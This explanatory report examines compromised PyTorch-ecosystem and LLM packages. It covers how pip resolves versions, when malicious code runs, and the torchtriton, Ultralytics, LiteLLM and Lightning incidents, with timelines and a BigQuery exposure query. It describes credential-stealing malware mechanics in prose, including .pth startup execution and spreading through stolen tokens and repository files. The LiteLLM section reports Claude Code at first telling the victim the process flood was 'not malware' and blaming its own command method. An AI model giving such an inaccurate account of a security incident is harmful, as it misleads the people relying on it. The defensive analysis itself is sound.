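# Compromised dependencies in machine-learning software: how widely PyTorch-ecosystem libraries are used and how exposure can be assessed

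## How a machine-learning software stack is built, and where a compromised package can enter

A compromised dependency is third-party software that contains code inserted by an attacker and reaches users' systems through normal installation and updates. Machine-learning software offers many openings for this because a team that trains or serves a model writes only part of the code it runs. The rest comes as packages, which are named, versioned bundles of code that an installer, usually pip, downloads and adds to a Python environment. The main public source of packages is PyPI, the Python Package Index. *An Empirical Study of Vulnerable Package Dependencies in LLM Repositories* (2025) scanned the import statements in open-source language-model projects and found 388 third-party packages, compared with 94 from Python's standard library.

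In 2026, attackers inserted credential-stealing code into releases of several widely used packages, including Lightning, a framework for training models with the deep-learning library PyTorch, and LiteLLM, a gateway that forwards requests to language models. Operators then need to know whether their system installed a compromised release, and assessing the overall damage requires knowing how many systems did. Both questions are harder to answer than they seem, mostly because of how Python software is assembled.

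### From a list of names to a running system

A project lists the packages it needs, which are its direct dependencies. Those packages list dependencies of their own, so the installer also fetches packages that nobody on the project asked for, called transitive dependencies. Each entry in these lists gives a package name and, optionally, a rule for which versions are acceptable. *Characterizing Deep Learning Package Supply Chains in PyPI* (Gao, He and colleagues, 2023) calls the listed packages installation dependencies and distinguishes them from import dependencies, the packages that the code loads with a line such as `import torch`. The name in an import line may differ from the package's name on PyPI, and two packages can supply the same import name, so searching source code for import lines gives a poor inventory of what an installer will fetch.

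The resolver, the part of the installer that picks versions, starts without complete information about dependencies. As pip's *Dependency Resolution* explains, pip picks the most recent version of the requested package, reads that version's dependencies, picks the most recent version of each, and continues until two choices conflict. In the manual's example, a package called tea depends on spoon and cup. When the newest version of cup is incompatible with the chosen version of spoon, pip goes back and tries older versions of cup until it finds a compatible one.

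For exposure, "newest first" matters more than the backtracking. A release that an attacker published ten minutes ago takes priority over the version everyone used yesterday, if the version rules allow it. The compromised LiteLLM release 1.82.8, which appeared on 24 March 2026, serves as a test case. Most of the rules below come from FutureSearch's analysis *LiteLLM Hack*, published the day after the company reported the malware. The two with `~=` follow from pip's definition of that operator.

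| Version rule | What it accepts | Admits 1.82.8? |
|---|---|---|
| `litellm` | any version | yes |
| `litellm>=1.80` | 1.80 or anything later | yes |
| `litellm>=1.0,<2.0` | anything from 1.0 up to, but not including, 2.0 | yes |
| `litellm~=1.80` | 1.80 or later within 1.x | yes |
| `litellm~=1.80.0` | 1.80.0 or later within 1.80.x | no |
| `litellm>=1.0,<1.82` | anything from 1.0 up to, but not including, 1.82 | no |
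| `litellm==1.80.0` | 1.80.0 only | no |

An extra ".0" in a version rule can determine whether a project is exposed. A project with a loose rule may still avoid a compromised release, because the resolver has to satisfy every rule in the environment at once, and a strict rule in another package can keep the installed version older. Upper limits on versions can also block a compromised new release, but packaging convention is to avoid them, and pip's manual discourages them because they make dependencies harder to manage.

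A lock file records the exact version of every package, direct and transitive, so that later installs use the same versions. According to PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) on the LiteLLM attack, a proper lock file must also include a hash of each file, a fingerprint computed from its contents. The output of `pip freeze` does not qualify because it lists versions without hashes. Several tools write real lock files, and according to Bite Code's *What’s up Python?*, pip itself can now produce and use one in a shared format, `pylock.toml`. A team that regenerates its lock file while a bad release is available will lock that release in. FutureSearch also points out that a lock file protects the builds of the team that holds it but not the users of a library that team publishes, because those users' installers read the loose version rule in the library's metadata. PyPI also recommends a "cooldown",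 a setting that makes the installer ignore anything published in the last few days.

The hash matters because a version number identifies a release, which can contain several files. One may be a source distribution, an archive from which the installer builds the package; the others are wheels, ready-to-install files for particular platforms. Pip chooses among them, so two machines can install the same version from different files. Until the summer of 2026, someone with a stolen publishing token could also have added a new file to a years-old release. PyPI now rejects uploads to releases older than 14 days. The developer Simon Willison (2026) relayed this change from PyPI's Seth Larson, who knew of no case of abuse.

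Files can also come from more than one index. PyTorch keeps its own index for nightly builds, and it distributed a package called torchtriton only through that index. In December 2022, someone registered the same name on PyPI. According to PyTorch, PyPI took precedence, so pip downloaded that person's package instead of PyTorch's. This happened without anyone breaking into PyTorch's project or changing its files.

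### Containers

On large training and serving systems, packages are often installed earlier, on a different machine. Engineers build an image, a stored copy of a complete software environment, and the machines run containers from it. *MHub.ai* (2026), an account of a platform for medical-imaging models, describes a container as an environment isolated from the host machine and set up for one model with all its dependencies. Docker, the best-known tool for this, stores an image as layers, one per build command, and images that start with the same layers share them. A compromised package in a popular base image would therefore be included in many images built on it, even though their owners never installed it.

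Such bases are common. *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (2026) reports that users of a Swiss supercomputer can bring their own images, but most rely on a few well-known ones, such as NVIDIA's PyTorch image. The supercomputer's platform also adds network and GPU libraries from the host when a container starts, so even a complete list of the image's contents would omit some of the software that runs. *Experience Deploying Containerized GenAI Services at an HPC Center* (2025) describes a computing centre where staff copy the official images of vLLM, a program for serving language models, into local registries. *The Missing Adapter Layer for Research Computing* (2026) describes a team that keeps old PyTorch images available so that research students can finish work in the environment they began with.

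Freezing an environment can keep a compromised release out or preserve it, depending on when the environment was frozen. An image built before the bad release stays clean even if its version rules are loose, but one that installed the release keeps the bad code until somebody rebuilds it, perhaps long after PyPI has removed the release. After the March attack, LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) said that users who had built an image with an unpinned `pip install litellm` that day might have the malware, while LiteLLM's official image, with its pinned dependencies, did not. The project's own Docker registry was affected in October, when attackers took over LiteLLM's release pipeline. Dholakia, Jaffer and colleagues (2026) reported in *Contained* that version 1.107.0 had gone there as well as to PyPI.

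### The layers of the PyTorch ecosystem

The bottom layer of the stack consists of `torch`, the package that contains PyTorch, and the libraries that let it use graphics processors, including the compiler Triton. *Meganeura* (2026), a paper on a rival GPU system, measured the installed size of `torch` and all its recursive dependencies, counting each file once, and found that they took up roughly a hundred times the space of the paper's own self-contained program. The layer also varies between machines. The paper's test machines ran PyTorch versions from 2.10 to 2.13 because the hardware vendors' channels lag by different amounts.

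The next libraries in the stack handle particular kinds of data, such as torchvision for images. Gao and colleagues mapped PyTorch's 3,278 direct and transitive dependents using data from November 2021, and found that 943 packages depended on torchvision. Training frameworks, such as Lightning, spare developers the repetitive code of a training run. *lightning PyPI Compromise* (2026), from the security company Snyk, describes the package `lightning` as the framework formerly distributed as `pytorch-lightning`, so an inventory search for only one name can miss the other.

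Model libraries supply ready-made architectures and the code to load trained weights. The best known is transformers, and a fault in it can affect a lot of other software. *Unveiling Large Language Model Supply Chain* (Hu, Nie and colleagues, 2025) counted 1,043 direct dependents, and more than 1,300 including indirect ones. Serving engines such as vLLM load a finished model and answer requests over a network.

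Gateways are used alongside this stack. LiteLLM, for example, forwards requests from applications to whichever model provider the operator has chosen, and it doesn't need PyTorch. The method of Gao and colleagues, which starts at torch and collects everything that depends on it, would not find such a package. Hu and colleagues instead searched PyPI and NPM (the JavaScript package store) by keyword and sorted 13,486 packages by function. Gateways made up 23% of them, inference tools 11% and training frameworks 8%. A language model did most of the sorting, and the shares count packages, many of which may have few users. Still, they show that a torch-centred map leaves out much of the software around language models. That matters for security because gateways are attractive targets for credential theft. MITRE's *CVE-2026-42208*, the official record of a LiteLLM flaw, refers to the credentials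 that the proxy manages.

### When a package's code runs

A malicious file on disk does no harm until its code runs. *Python Import as an Execution Boundary* (Chen and Li, 2026) distinguishes selection (which file a name resolves to) from activation (what that file executes). The paper covers bugs in legitimate packages, but the same mechanics apply to hostile ones. Package code can run without anyone calling its functions at three points: during installation, on import, and whenever Python starts.

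A compromised package can first run code during installation. A source distribution can contain `setup.py`, a Python program that runs during the build, and *Unveiling Malicious Logic* (2025) classes malicious code placed there as install-time execution. Pip unpacks wheels without a build step. According to pip's *More on Dependency Resolution*, pip has to build a source distribution to find out its dependencies. Code from a version that pip considers and then rejects can therefore run on a machine, and investigators will find no record of that version being installed.

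The second point at which a package can run code is import. The first time a program imports a module, Python executes all of the module's top-level code, including the `__init__.py` file of the package that contains it and whatever that file imports in turn. The body of an ordinary function runs only when something calls it, so the reach of import-time malware depends on where the attacker put it. The malicious code in Lightning 2.6.2 and 2.6.3 started as soon as a program imported the package, according to *MAL-2026-3201* (2026), an entry in the open vulnerability database OSV. In LiteLLM 1.82.7, the malicious code was in a file belonging to the proxy server, and FutureSearch concluded that developers who used only the client library had not triggered it. Packages do tend to import their declared dependencies. Gao and colleagues checked 338 packages in the PyTorch supply chain and found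 that 334 contained imports of the PyTorch-related packages they declared, although an import statement in the code does not prove that any given run reached it.

The third moment comes each time Python starts and loads a module called `site`. This module looks for `.pth` files in the folder that holds installed packages. These files mainly add folders to the search path, but according to Python's *site* documentation, Python executes any line in them that begins with `import`, whether or not the program will use the package. Python also tries to import modules named `sitecustomize` and `usercustomize`, which can contain any code. Only the rarely used `-S` option turns all of this off. LiteLLM 1.82.8 included a `.pth` file with an executable `import` line.

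According to Python's documentation, code in a `.pth` file runs when an interpreter starts. The pip process that copies the file into place has already started, so the malware in that release would first run when the next Python process starts in that environment. PyPI and FutureSearch both wrote instead that it ran on install. On a laptop, the next Python process may start within seconds. If the install is the last Python command in an image build, the malware would first run later, on whatever machine starts the container, where it could have access to that machine's credentials.

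Python is narrowing this route. Warsaw (2026), in *PEP 829*, proposed replacing executable lines in `.pth` files with separate `.start` files that name a function to call, which are easier to audit. In its *PEP 829* decision, the Python Steering Council accepted the plan but noted that it leaves the broader threat largely unchanged, since a hostile package can also ship a `.start` file. Python 3.15 introduced `.start` files, and executable `.pth` lines will work until Python 3.18. Older interpreters keep the old behaviour, including the Python 3.10 used by the PyTorch images in *The Missing Adapter Layer for Research Computing*.

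When malicious code usually runs depends on the kind of attack. *Cutting the Gordian Knot* (2026) reports finding 219 malicious packages on PyPI, of which 94.4% ran at install time and 4.2% on import. These proportions are a poor guide to the AI incidents because most PyPI malware, according to PyPI, arrives as new packages under invented or lookalike names, whereas the attackers of 2026 injected code into packages already in wide use. The malicious code in Lightning ran on import, and that in LiteLLM ran on import or at start-up. The fake torchtriton package of 2022 also ran only when imported.

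Which machines a compromised package's code runs on depends on when it runs. Suppose a build server installs the package into an image that five hundred training machines then run. Install-time code runs once, on the build server, and can read that server's secrets. Import-time code runs on each training machine whose job imports the package. Start-up code runs on all five hundred, including those that use Python for something unrelated.

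### Vulnerable packages and compromised ones

A compromised package contains an attacker's code, which acts by itself once it runs, whereas a vulnerable package contains a mistake that somebody still has to exploit. LiteLLM was both in the spring of 2026. *Security Update*, by its chief executive and chief technology officer, Dholakia and Jaffer, describes a flaw in how the proxy checks keys, which let a request with a specially crafted header reach the proxy's database. The attacker needed a network path to a running proxy, and the damage depended on the database's permissions and contents. The entry at NVD, the US government's vulnerability database, shows that the flaw was added to the official US catalogue of vulnerabilities known to be under exploitation on 8 May 2026.

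The database flaw affected LiteLLM versions 1.81.16 to 1.83.6. After the March compromise, LiteLLM told users to pin version 1.82.6 or earlier, and then released 1.83.0 as a clean replacement. Versions 1.82.6 and 1.83.0 were free of the attacker's code but still had the database flaw.

Vulnerabilities and compromises also need different remedies. Upgrading fixes a vulnerability, but credentials that a compromised release has already sent out stay valid until someone replaces them. A scan of a system's current contents can determine whether it is vulnerable now, but a system that is clean now may have been compromised earlier. Databases do not clearly separate the two. The Lightning compromise has a malicious-package identifier in OSV and also an ordinary vulnerability number, under which GitLab's *CVE-2026-44484* (2026) lists it with the package name `pytorch-lightning`.

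### Five questions

Whether a compromised release harmed a system comes down to a chain of questions.

1. Could anyone download the bad version at the time? The period when this was possible is the exposure window, and even its length can be in dispute: for LiteLLM in March, LiteLLM gave about 40 minutes, FutureSearch 46, and PyPI 2 hours 32 minutes. Removal from PyPI does not close every door. The *Cutting the Gordian Knot* researchers found more than 4,500 malicious packages on PyPI's major downstream mirrors.
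2. Did a resolver choose it? That depends on the version rules, on any lock file or cooldown, and on whether anyone ran an install during the window at all.
3. Did the installer put it into an environment or an image, and where did copies of that image go?
4. Did its code run? For Lightning this means asking whether a program imported the package; for LiteLLM 1.82.8, whether Python started.
5. What could that code reach? LiteLLM listed environment variables, SSH keys, cloud credentials, Kubernetes tokens and database passwords among the malware's targets. The same release is a small problem in a container that holds none of these and a large one on a build server with the right to publish packages. PyPI describes attackers using stolen publishing tokens to compromise the next project.

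A "no" to any of these questions usually ends the inquiry. The exception is when pip builds a source distribution and then rejects it, because building it runs code even though the answers to the second and third questions are no.

The share of systems using a package that were hit is the product of three proportions: the share that ran an install during the window, the share of those that resolved to the bad version, and the share of those that ran its code. With invented figures of 10%, 50% and 80%, the result is 4%. Errors multiply too, so if each proportion might be wrong by a factor of two, the result might be wrong by a factor of eight.

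Whether a single system was exposed is a matter of fact, and population figures barely help establish it. Ruling out exposure requires checking every machine that built or ran the pipeline, as it stood during the exposure window. LiteLLM's notice lists `pip show litellm` as a first check. The command prints the version in the current environment, which may have been created weeks after the one in question, so the notice also lists build logs and deployment records.

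## Case reports: what happened when AI packages were compromised

Detailed public accounts exist for four compromises of AI packages: torchtriton in 2022, Ultralytics in 2024, and LiteLLM and Lightning in 2026. Maintainers, PyPI's staff, security companies and one victim wrote these accounts, mostly within hours or days. The accounts agree on the outline of each attack but contradict one another on details needed to determine whether a machine was exposed, such as when a malicious release became unavailable and what triggered its code.

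### torchtriton, December 2022

A stranger registered a package called torchtriton on PyPI, and it reached users of PyTorch's nightly builds, which are development versions for people who want changes before the next stable release. PyTorch asked everyone who had installed a nightly build on Linux with pip between 25 and 30 December to uninstall it. The attack did not affect the stable releases.

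PyTorch attributed the substitution to PyPI taking precedence over other indexes. According to pip's documentation, however, pip does not rank indexes. It gathers candidates from every configured index and installs the best match, normally the highest version allowed. A stranger's package with a high enough version number can therefore be installed instead of the intended one, and listing a private index first gives no protection. PyTorch's fix works under either explanation. PyTorch switched to a dependency with a new name, pytorch-triton, and registered a dummy package on PyPI to prevent a repeat.

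The fake package contained a malicious program that ran when code imported `triton`. PyTorch does not import `triton` by default, so some people who installed the package probably never ran the program. When it ran, the program collected the machine's environment variables, user name and list of accounts, the contents of the SSH folder, and up to 1,000 files from the home directory. It skipped files of 99,999 bytes or more, which excluded model weights but not keys or passwords. The program sent the data out in encrypted DNS queries, the lookups that translate domain names into addresses.

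PyTorch learned of the package at about 16:40 GMT on 30 December, five days into the exposure window, but did not explain how in its notice. The notice included a command that checks the current Python environment for the malicious program. It locates the `triton` package without importing it, which matters because an import would have started the malware. According to Wiz (2022), a cloud-security company, the package's creator later said they had meant no harm and had deleted all the data. Victims could not verify the deletion, so it was still sensible to replace the keys.

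### Ultralytics, December 2024

Ultralytics publishes a widely used library for detecting objects in images. The attacker got in through the project's release process, which ran on GitHub Actions, GitHub's CI service. Anyone could propose a change to the project, and one of its workflows copied the name of the proposed branch into a command line. The attacker submitted a branch whose name was itself a command. Snyk's *Ultralytics AI Pwn Request Supply Chain Attack* traces the weakness to August 2024, when researcher Adnan Khan reported it. Ultralytics fixed it the same day but reintroduced it ten days later.

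From there the attacker tampered with a cache that the project used when building releases. PyPI's *Supply-chain attack analysis* (2024) concluded from signed publishing records that the first bad versions came from the project's normal workflow. Version 8.3.41 appeared on the evening of 4 December and stayed up for about 12 hours. Three and a half hours after its removal, a maintainer triggered another release, 8.3.42, which also contained the miner and stayed up for an hour.

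Ultralytics then banned the account that had submitted the branches. On 7 December the attacker uploaded 8.3.45 and 8.3.46 directly to PyPI, using a publishing token that the project had never revoked. According to PyPI, the token may have been left over from before the project switched to a safer publishing method. These versions stayed available for about 8 and 7.5 hours respectively. Schulz, Tracey and colleagues (2024) wrote that the malicious packages were available for over 12 hours, which fits the first release alone. By Snyk's timestamps, at least one malicious version was available for nearly 22 hours in total.

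The attacker had altered two functions in the library, one to download a miner for the cryptocurrency Monero and the other to run it. Installing the package, or importing it without calling those functions, should not have started the miner. Users mostly lost processor time. The project lost more, because the script that ran in its workflow also sent out GitHub tokens and other secrets.

A miner is hard to hide because it makes money only by using the processor. Less than three hours after 8.3.41 appeared, a user of Google Colab, a service that runs notebooks on Google's machines, complained that Google had blocked their account for mining. By morning other users had reported processors running at 100%, and one had noticed that the package on PyPI did not match the code on GitHub. Some warnings went to other projects that used the library, including an add-on for the image-generation tool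 ComfyUI and a program that translates comics. Users of those projects may not have known they had Ultralytics installed. Snyk told people to search their installation logs for the four periods.

### LiteLLM, 24 March 2026

Attackers got into LiteLLM through Trivy, an open-source security scanner. The project's CI system ran Trivy without pinning its version, and so picked up a compromised copy. Dholakia and Jaff (2026) explain in *Security Townhall Updates* that every step of the pipeline shared one environment, which held long-lived credentials for publishing to PyPI and two container registries. The scanner could therefore read those credentials, although it only needed to read code.

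Other accounts give different routes into LiteLLM. FutureSearch blamed a compromised maintainer account, which LiteLLM had also suspected at first. Elsewhere in the same analysis, it blamed a malicious scanner from the security company Checkmarx. PyPI supports the town-hall post's explanation that a publishing token was exposed through Trivy. Datadog Security Labs traced the wider campaign through Trivy, the JavaScript package registry npm, the internal GitHub of Trivy's maker Aqua Security, and Checkmarx before the attackers reached LiteLLM. Three days later, they compromised Telnyx, a telephone-services library.

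#### How long the releases were available

Sources disagree about how long the compromised LiteLLM versions could be installed from PyPI. LiteLLM gives about 40 minutes, FutureSearch 46 minutes and PyPI 2 hours 32 minutes. Red Sky Alliance's *LiteLLM PYTHON* gives approximately three hours, ending at about 13:38 UTC. All four count from 10:39, when version 1.82.7 appeared; 1.82.8 followed at 10:52. They differ on when PyPI quarantined the package, which means blocking installation while staff investigate. FutureSearch put the quarantine at 11:25.

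The short figures cannot be right. FutureSearch's *Catching the LiteLLM PyPI Attack*, a transcript of the session in which one of its engineers found the malware, shows him downloading a fresh copy of 1.82.8 from PyPI at 11:58, with the malicious file still inside. PyPI counted 1 hour 19 minutes from upload to first report. Counting from 10:39, that gives 11:58, which is when the transcript shows the engineer emailing PyPI's security team. The full 2 hours 32 minutes puts the quarantine at about 13:11. PyPI imposed the quarantine and holds the logs, so its figure is the one to use.

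An operator who trusted the 40-minute figure would have cleared every machine that installed LiteLLM between about 11:20 and 13:11. LiteLLM told users to check a longer period, from 10:39 to 16:00, by which time it had worked with PyPI to delete the files. But the scripts it offered for searching CI logs stop at 12:44 by default, so unless the user changes that setting, they miss the last 27 minutes before the quarantine at 13:11. LiteLLM's team and the security firm Veria Labs also checked the 20 versions before the compromised ones, and neither found signs of tampering.

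#### How an engineer found it

At 10:58, six minutes after LiteLLM 1.82.8 appeared, the code editor Cursor started a plugin on the FutureSearch engineer's laptop through `uvx`, a tool that downloads a Python program with its dependencies and runs it immediately. The plugin, which FutureSearch had mostly stopped using, accepted any version of LiteLLM. In the engineer's own project on the same laptop, a version rule had kept LiteLLM at 1.70.4, so someone checking only that project would have found nothing wrong.

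The malware in version 1.82.8 ran from a `.pth` file, which Python reads whenever it starts. It first launched another Python process to steal data. That process read the same file and launched another, and so on, until about 11,000 processes had frozen the laptop. At 11:07 the malware began installing a program that would survive a restart, but the program's file was still empty when the engineer forced a shutdown at 11:09.

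He then asked Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, to work out what had happened. It replied that the pattern he had seen was "not malware" and attributed it to its own method of running commands. He kept asking, and at 11:40 it found the malicious file in a cache of downloaded packages. After he had published a warning, reopening Cursor set off the malware a second time, and he had to ask for another purge.

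*Malware Ran on My Mac Today*, by yhc509, describes a similar case. A Mac froze a minute after a Claude Code plugin was installed, and its owner rebooted three or four times before finding more than a thousand Python processes.

The runaway processes resulted from a mistake in the malware. FutureSearch's *How a Poisoned litellm Package Compromised an MCP Server in Cursor* cites the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who pointed out that the attack would have gone unnoticed for much longer without the error. The history of version 1.82.7 supports this. It had been on PyPI 13 minutes longer than 1.82.8, but it had no `.pth` file, so it lacked this bug and would not have frozen anyone's laptop in this way. FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) at first named only 1.82.8. FutureSearch added 1.82.7 at 12:30, after the crash had drawn attention to the project.

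#### What the malware took, and who heard about it

Besides the keys and passwords that LiteLLM listed, the malware collected command histories and cryptocurrency wallets. Inside Kubernetes, a system for running containers across many machines, it tried to read every secret in the cluster and place a privileged container on each machine. One infected container could therefore expose machines that had never installed LiteLLM. In the laptop case, the engineer found no sign that the malware had spread to his company's cluster, but he had to assume it had already sent out his SSH keys and cloud credentials.

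LiteLLM warned anyone who had installed it without pinning a version during the window, including people who got it through another package. It said the compromise did not affect users of its hosted service or official container image, or anyone who had installed from the source code on GitHub.

News also spread through a public issue on the project's GitHub page, which the attackers seem to have tried to suppress. By 13:03 the owner's account had closed the issue as "not planned", and hundreds of bots were flooding the discussion. FutureSearch cites an analysis by Rami McCarthy, who found that 76% of the bot accounts had also been used earlier to drown out warnings about Trivy.

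### Lightning, 30 April 2026

Nobody has established how the attackers got into Lightning. On 12 May, the maintainers' advisory, which GitLab reproduces, still described the cause as under investigation. Outside analysts agree that the bad releases bypassed the project's normal release process. Snyk thinks the attackers almost certainly held the project's long-lived PyPI token. Costa is more cautious in *Anatomy of the Lightning PyPI compromise*, writing that the evidence points to valid publishing credentials, but that these could have come from a leaked token, a hijacked maintainer account or an infected workstation.

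Lightning's maintainers had prepared version 2.6.2 in March, but publishing failed, and a user had filed an issue asking why it was missing from PyPI. When the attackers published their own 2.6.2 six weeks later, anyone waiting for the release had little reason to be suspicious.

Plate (2026), in *Popular lightning PyPI Package Backdoored in Latest Shai-Hulud Wave*, reports that version 2.6.2 appeared at 12:45 UTC and 2.6.3 at 12:52, and that PyPI quarantined both at about 15:00, which gives an exposure window of roughly two and a quarter hours. Sonatype's *PyTorch Lightning Compromised With Two Malicious Package Versions Published* puts the releases 13 minutes apart instead of seven, but this makes no practical difference because the window opens with the first release. Because Plate gives only an approximate quarantine time, a careful log search should run well past 15:00.

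#### Installation or import

The malware in the `lightning` package ran when the package was imported, because the added lines, which Plate and Snyk both reproduce, sit at the top level of its `__init__.py`. Snyk also identifies the 2.6.3 file as a wheel, which pip only unpacks, so installation alone did not start the malware. Semgrep's *Shai-Hulud Themed Malware Found in the PyTorch Lightning AI Training Library* (2026) gives import as the trigger in its summary, but its text says that running `pip install lightning` was enough.

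A build server that installed Lightning but never imported it therefore probably didn't leak its secrets, though it may have passed the package on in an image. But imports are easy to overlook. Snyk's examples include a single line typed in a notebook and a CI step that imports the framework just to read its version number. Checking for the bad version that way would have started the malware.

#### What it took and how it spread

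The import started a background process with its output suppressed, while the framework kept working normally. The process downloaded Bun, a program for running JavaScript, and used it to run an 11-megabyte credential stealer. Plate found that the stealer read more than 90 kinds of file on each operating system and copied stored secrets from Amazon's, Microsoft's and Google's clouds. On GitHub's Linux build machines, it also read secrets from the memory of the program running the job, which bypasses GitHub's masking of secrets in logs. It quit if the machine's language settings were Russian, so it would have taken nothing from those few machines.

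The stealer could also spread by using a stolen npm token to republish the victim's JavaScript packages with itself inside. If it had a suitable GitHub token, it added files to the victim's repositories that would run it again when a colleague opened the project in a code editor or in Claude Code. Removing Lightning from the first machine would not have undone these changes. A team that had never used Lightning could still have been exposed to the same malware through a colleague's repository or a JavaScript package.

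Security companies recognised the design from Shai-Hulud, a family of self-spreading malware that had been moving through npm since September 2025, but they disagreed about who was behind this version. Wiz was confident that one operator ran the broader campaign, while Socket thought a separate group was following the same methods.

#### Discovery and warnings

This time an automatic scan, rather than a crashed machine, revealed the malware. Plate's employer, Endor Labs, scans new packages and flagged version 2.6.2 five minutes after it appeared. The stealer was hard to notice on infected machines but easy to spot in the package, because it was a huge block of scrambled JavaScript inside a Python library.

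Between 13:13 and 14:07, users filed four issues on the project's GitHub page to warn the maintainers. An account called pl-ghost, which the project normally used for automated chores, closed each of them within minutes. Peter van der Zee, an engineer at Socket, filed three of them and used the last to tell the maintainers that the attacker was closing the reports. A maintainer replied at 14:11, almost an hour after the first issue. In both the LiteLLM and Lightning attacks, a user who checked the project's issue page during the window could have found the warning closed, so the absence of an open warning there is weak evidence that a release is safe.

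The maintainers told anyone who had installed the affected versions to replace all credentials, rebuild their systems and return to 2.6.1. The advisory's title, "Compromise of PyTorch Lightning PyPi Package Versions", caused lasting confusion because PyPI has both a `lightning` and a `pytorch-lightning` package. Snyk and Costa found that the attackers had compromised only `lightning`. The older `pytorch-lightning` does not depend on `lightning`, so people who used it alone were not exposed.

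Vulnerability databases list the compromised package under two different names. The malware entry at OSV lists it as `lightning` and includes both bad versions. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-508* (2026), an advisory from 29 June, gives the package as `pytorch-lightning` and includes only 2.6.3, a version that package never had. A tool that relied on the June advisory alone would miss every real infection. The correct entry appeared at 16:53 UTC on the day of the attack, almost two hours after the quarantine, so it could only help people find malware they had already installed.

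### Other cases in 2026

An attacker compromised xinference, a library for serving models, on 22 April, eight days before Lightning. Later cases include mistralai (version 2.4.6), the Python client for Mistral's models, in May; LiteLLM again (version 1.107.0) in October; and Microsoft's Agent Framework, a toolkit for building AI agents, in November.

The same malware also reached scientific software. Endor Labs' *Shai-Hulud "Hades" Wave Hits Six PyPI Bioinformatics Packages via Stolen Tokens* describes an attack on 8 June in which all six releases appeared within a minute. They were quarantined half an hour later, much sooner than in March or April.

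### The delay between warning and removal

An exposure window consists of the time until somebody notices a problem and the time from then until the release becomes unavailable. The table lists these separately where the accounts give enough detail. For the first part, PyPI's figures for LiteLLM and Telnyx run from upload to the first report PyPI received. The other figures, calculated from Snyk's and Plate's timelines, run from upload to the first recorded sign of trouble, which may not have reached PyPI immediately.

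| Release | First sign of trouble | From then to removal or quarantine | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ultralytics 8.3.41 | 2 h 55 min (blocked Colab account) | 9 h 29 min | 12 h 24 min |
| Ultralytics 8.3.45 | 2 h 18 min (researcher's public warning) | 6 h 9 min | 8 h 27 min |
| LiteLLM, March 2026 | 1 h 19 min (report to PyPI) | 1 h 12 min | 2 h 32 min |
| Telnyx, March 2026 | 1 h 45 min (report to PyPI) | 1 h 57 min | 3 h 42 min |
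| Lightning 2.6.2 | 5 min (automatic scan) | about 2 h 10 min | about 2 h 15 min |

In every case except LiteLLM, the malicious release was available for longer after the first sign of a problem than before it. Lightning was the most extreme case, because a scanner flagged the release after five minutes but it stayed available for another two hours. Faster detection alone would have done little to protect people who installed it during those two hours. PyPI has begun to automate its response. It gives extra weight to reports from trusted researchers, and enough of these reports trigger a quarantine without waiting for staff. This system quarantined Telnyx, but almost two hours after the first report.

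Users can also protect themselves by waiting before they install a new release. PyPI's guidance suggests three days, which is longer than any window in the table. That would not have been long enough for torchtriton, which was available for five days.

A cooldown relies on somebody else finding the malware in the meantime. A scanner found the Lightning malware, and scanners work whether or not anyone installs the package. The first report of the LiteLLM malware came from a victim whose laptop crashed after software on it fetched a six-minute-old release. If every user had been waiting three days, the laptop would not have crashed on the first morning, and discovery would have depended on researchers spotting a less conspicuous file. Cooldowns should therefore work well against malware that scanners recognise, but the LiteLLM case gives less reason for confidence about other malware.

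### Compromises that nobody reports

All four main cases became public because someone noticed something wrong. The Ultralytics compromise was noticed because of processor load and the LiteLLM one because of a crash, side effects that a more careful attacker interested only in stealing passwords could have avoided. Lightning's malware caused neither but was easy to recognise in the package itself. A small, inconspicuous credential stealer that ran once and stopped would show none of these signs. There may be many such cases or hardly any, and it is impossible to tell which from reports of the cases that were discovered.

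The same problem affects the lengths of the windows. A window's length is known only once it has closed, so a compromised release that goes undetected for a year is not counted until the year is over, and one that is still undetected is not counted at all. The two or three hours seen in the 2026 cases are therefore likely to be shorter than the typical window among all cases.

The incidents also don't establish how often compromises happen. Costa lists seven in the six weeks from Trivy to Lightning, but they are closer to a single outbreak than to seven independent events. Attackers can use credentials stolen from one victim to compromise the next, as they did in moving from Trivy to LiteLLM, and several of the seven share code. Neither a quiet month nor another burst would be surprising.

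Case reports are much better at explaining how a compromise happened than at measuring how much a particular weakness raises the risk. For example, long-lived publishing tokens appear in the accounts of Ultralytics, LiteLLM and, probably, Lightning. Costa checked seven packages from Lightning's makers and found that six were still published with such tokens. The attackers hit one of the six. Measuring the danger of these tokens would also require counting the other five and all the packages elsewhere that use them and have had no trouble, and no incident report covers those.

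## Download records: how often a package is fetched

PyPI publishes a record of the files it sends out, and anyone can query it. After a compromise, this record gives the quickest estimate of how far a bad release spread. But it counts downloads, not people, machines or infections, so the number of affected systems can be much lower or much higher than the download count.

### What the log contains

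A program called Linehaul streams PyPI's download logs into BigQuery, Google's database service. PyPI's *BigQuery Datasets* describes the resulting public table, `file_downloads`, which has one row per download. The Python Packaging User Guide's *Analyzing PyPI package downloads* lists the most useful columns: the time, project, package version, installer and Python version. No column identifies the user or the machine, so the table can't show whether two downloads went to the same machine.

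Pip also checks for the environment variables that CI services set, and the log has a column for the result. A blank in that column doesn't mean that a person ran the command, because those variables usually aren't available inside a Docker build, and an install there goes unflagged even when a CI service started the build. PyPI Stats includes CI downloads in all its figures, and its *FAQs* state that there is no easy way to attribute downloads to CI.

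A query for the March 2026 attack on LiteLLM, adapted from the guide's examples, looks like this:

```sql
SELECT file.version, details.installer.name, COUNT(*) AS downloads
FROM `bigquery-public-data.pypi.file_downloads`
WHERE file.project = 'litellm'
  AND timestamp >= '2026-03-24 10:39:00'
  AND timestamp <  '2026-03-24 13:11:00'
GROUP BY 1, 2
ORDER BY downloads DESC
```

It returns download counts for every version in the exposure window, split by installer. The split matters because many older statistics counted pip alone. In the guide's undated example, pip accounted for 93% of downloads of pytest, a testing tool. For LiteLLM 1.82.8, pip's share was 71%, because many users had moved to the newer installer uv.

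The log still has the download records of releases that PyPI has deleted. A second public table keeps the metadata of every release, including deleted ones. The guide shows how to extract a deleted file's name and hash from this table, so that an investigator can compare them with copies left in a cache.

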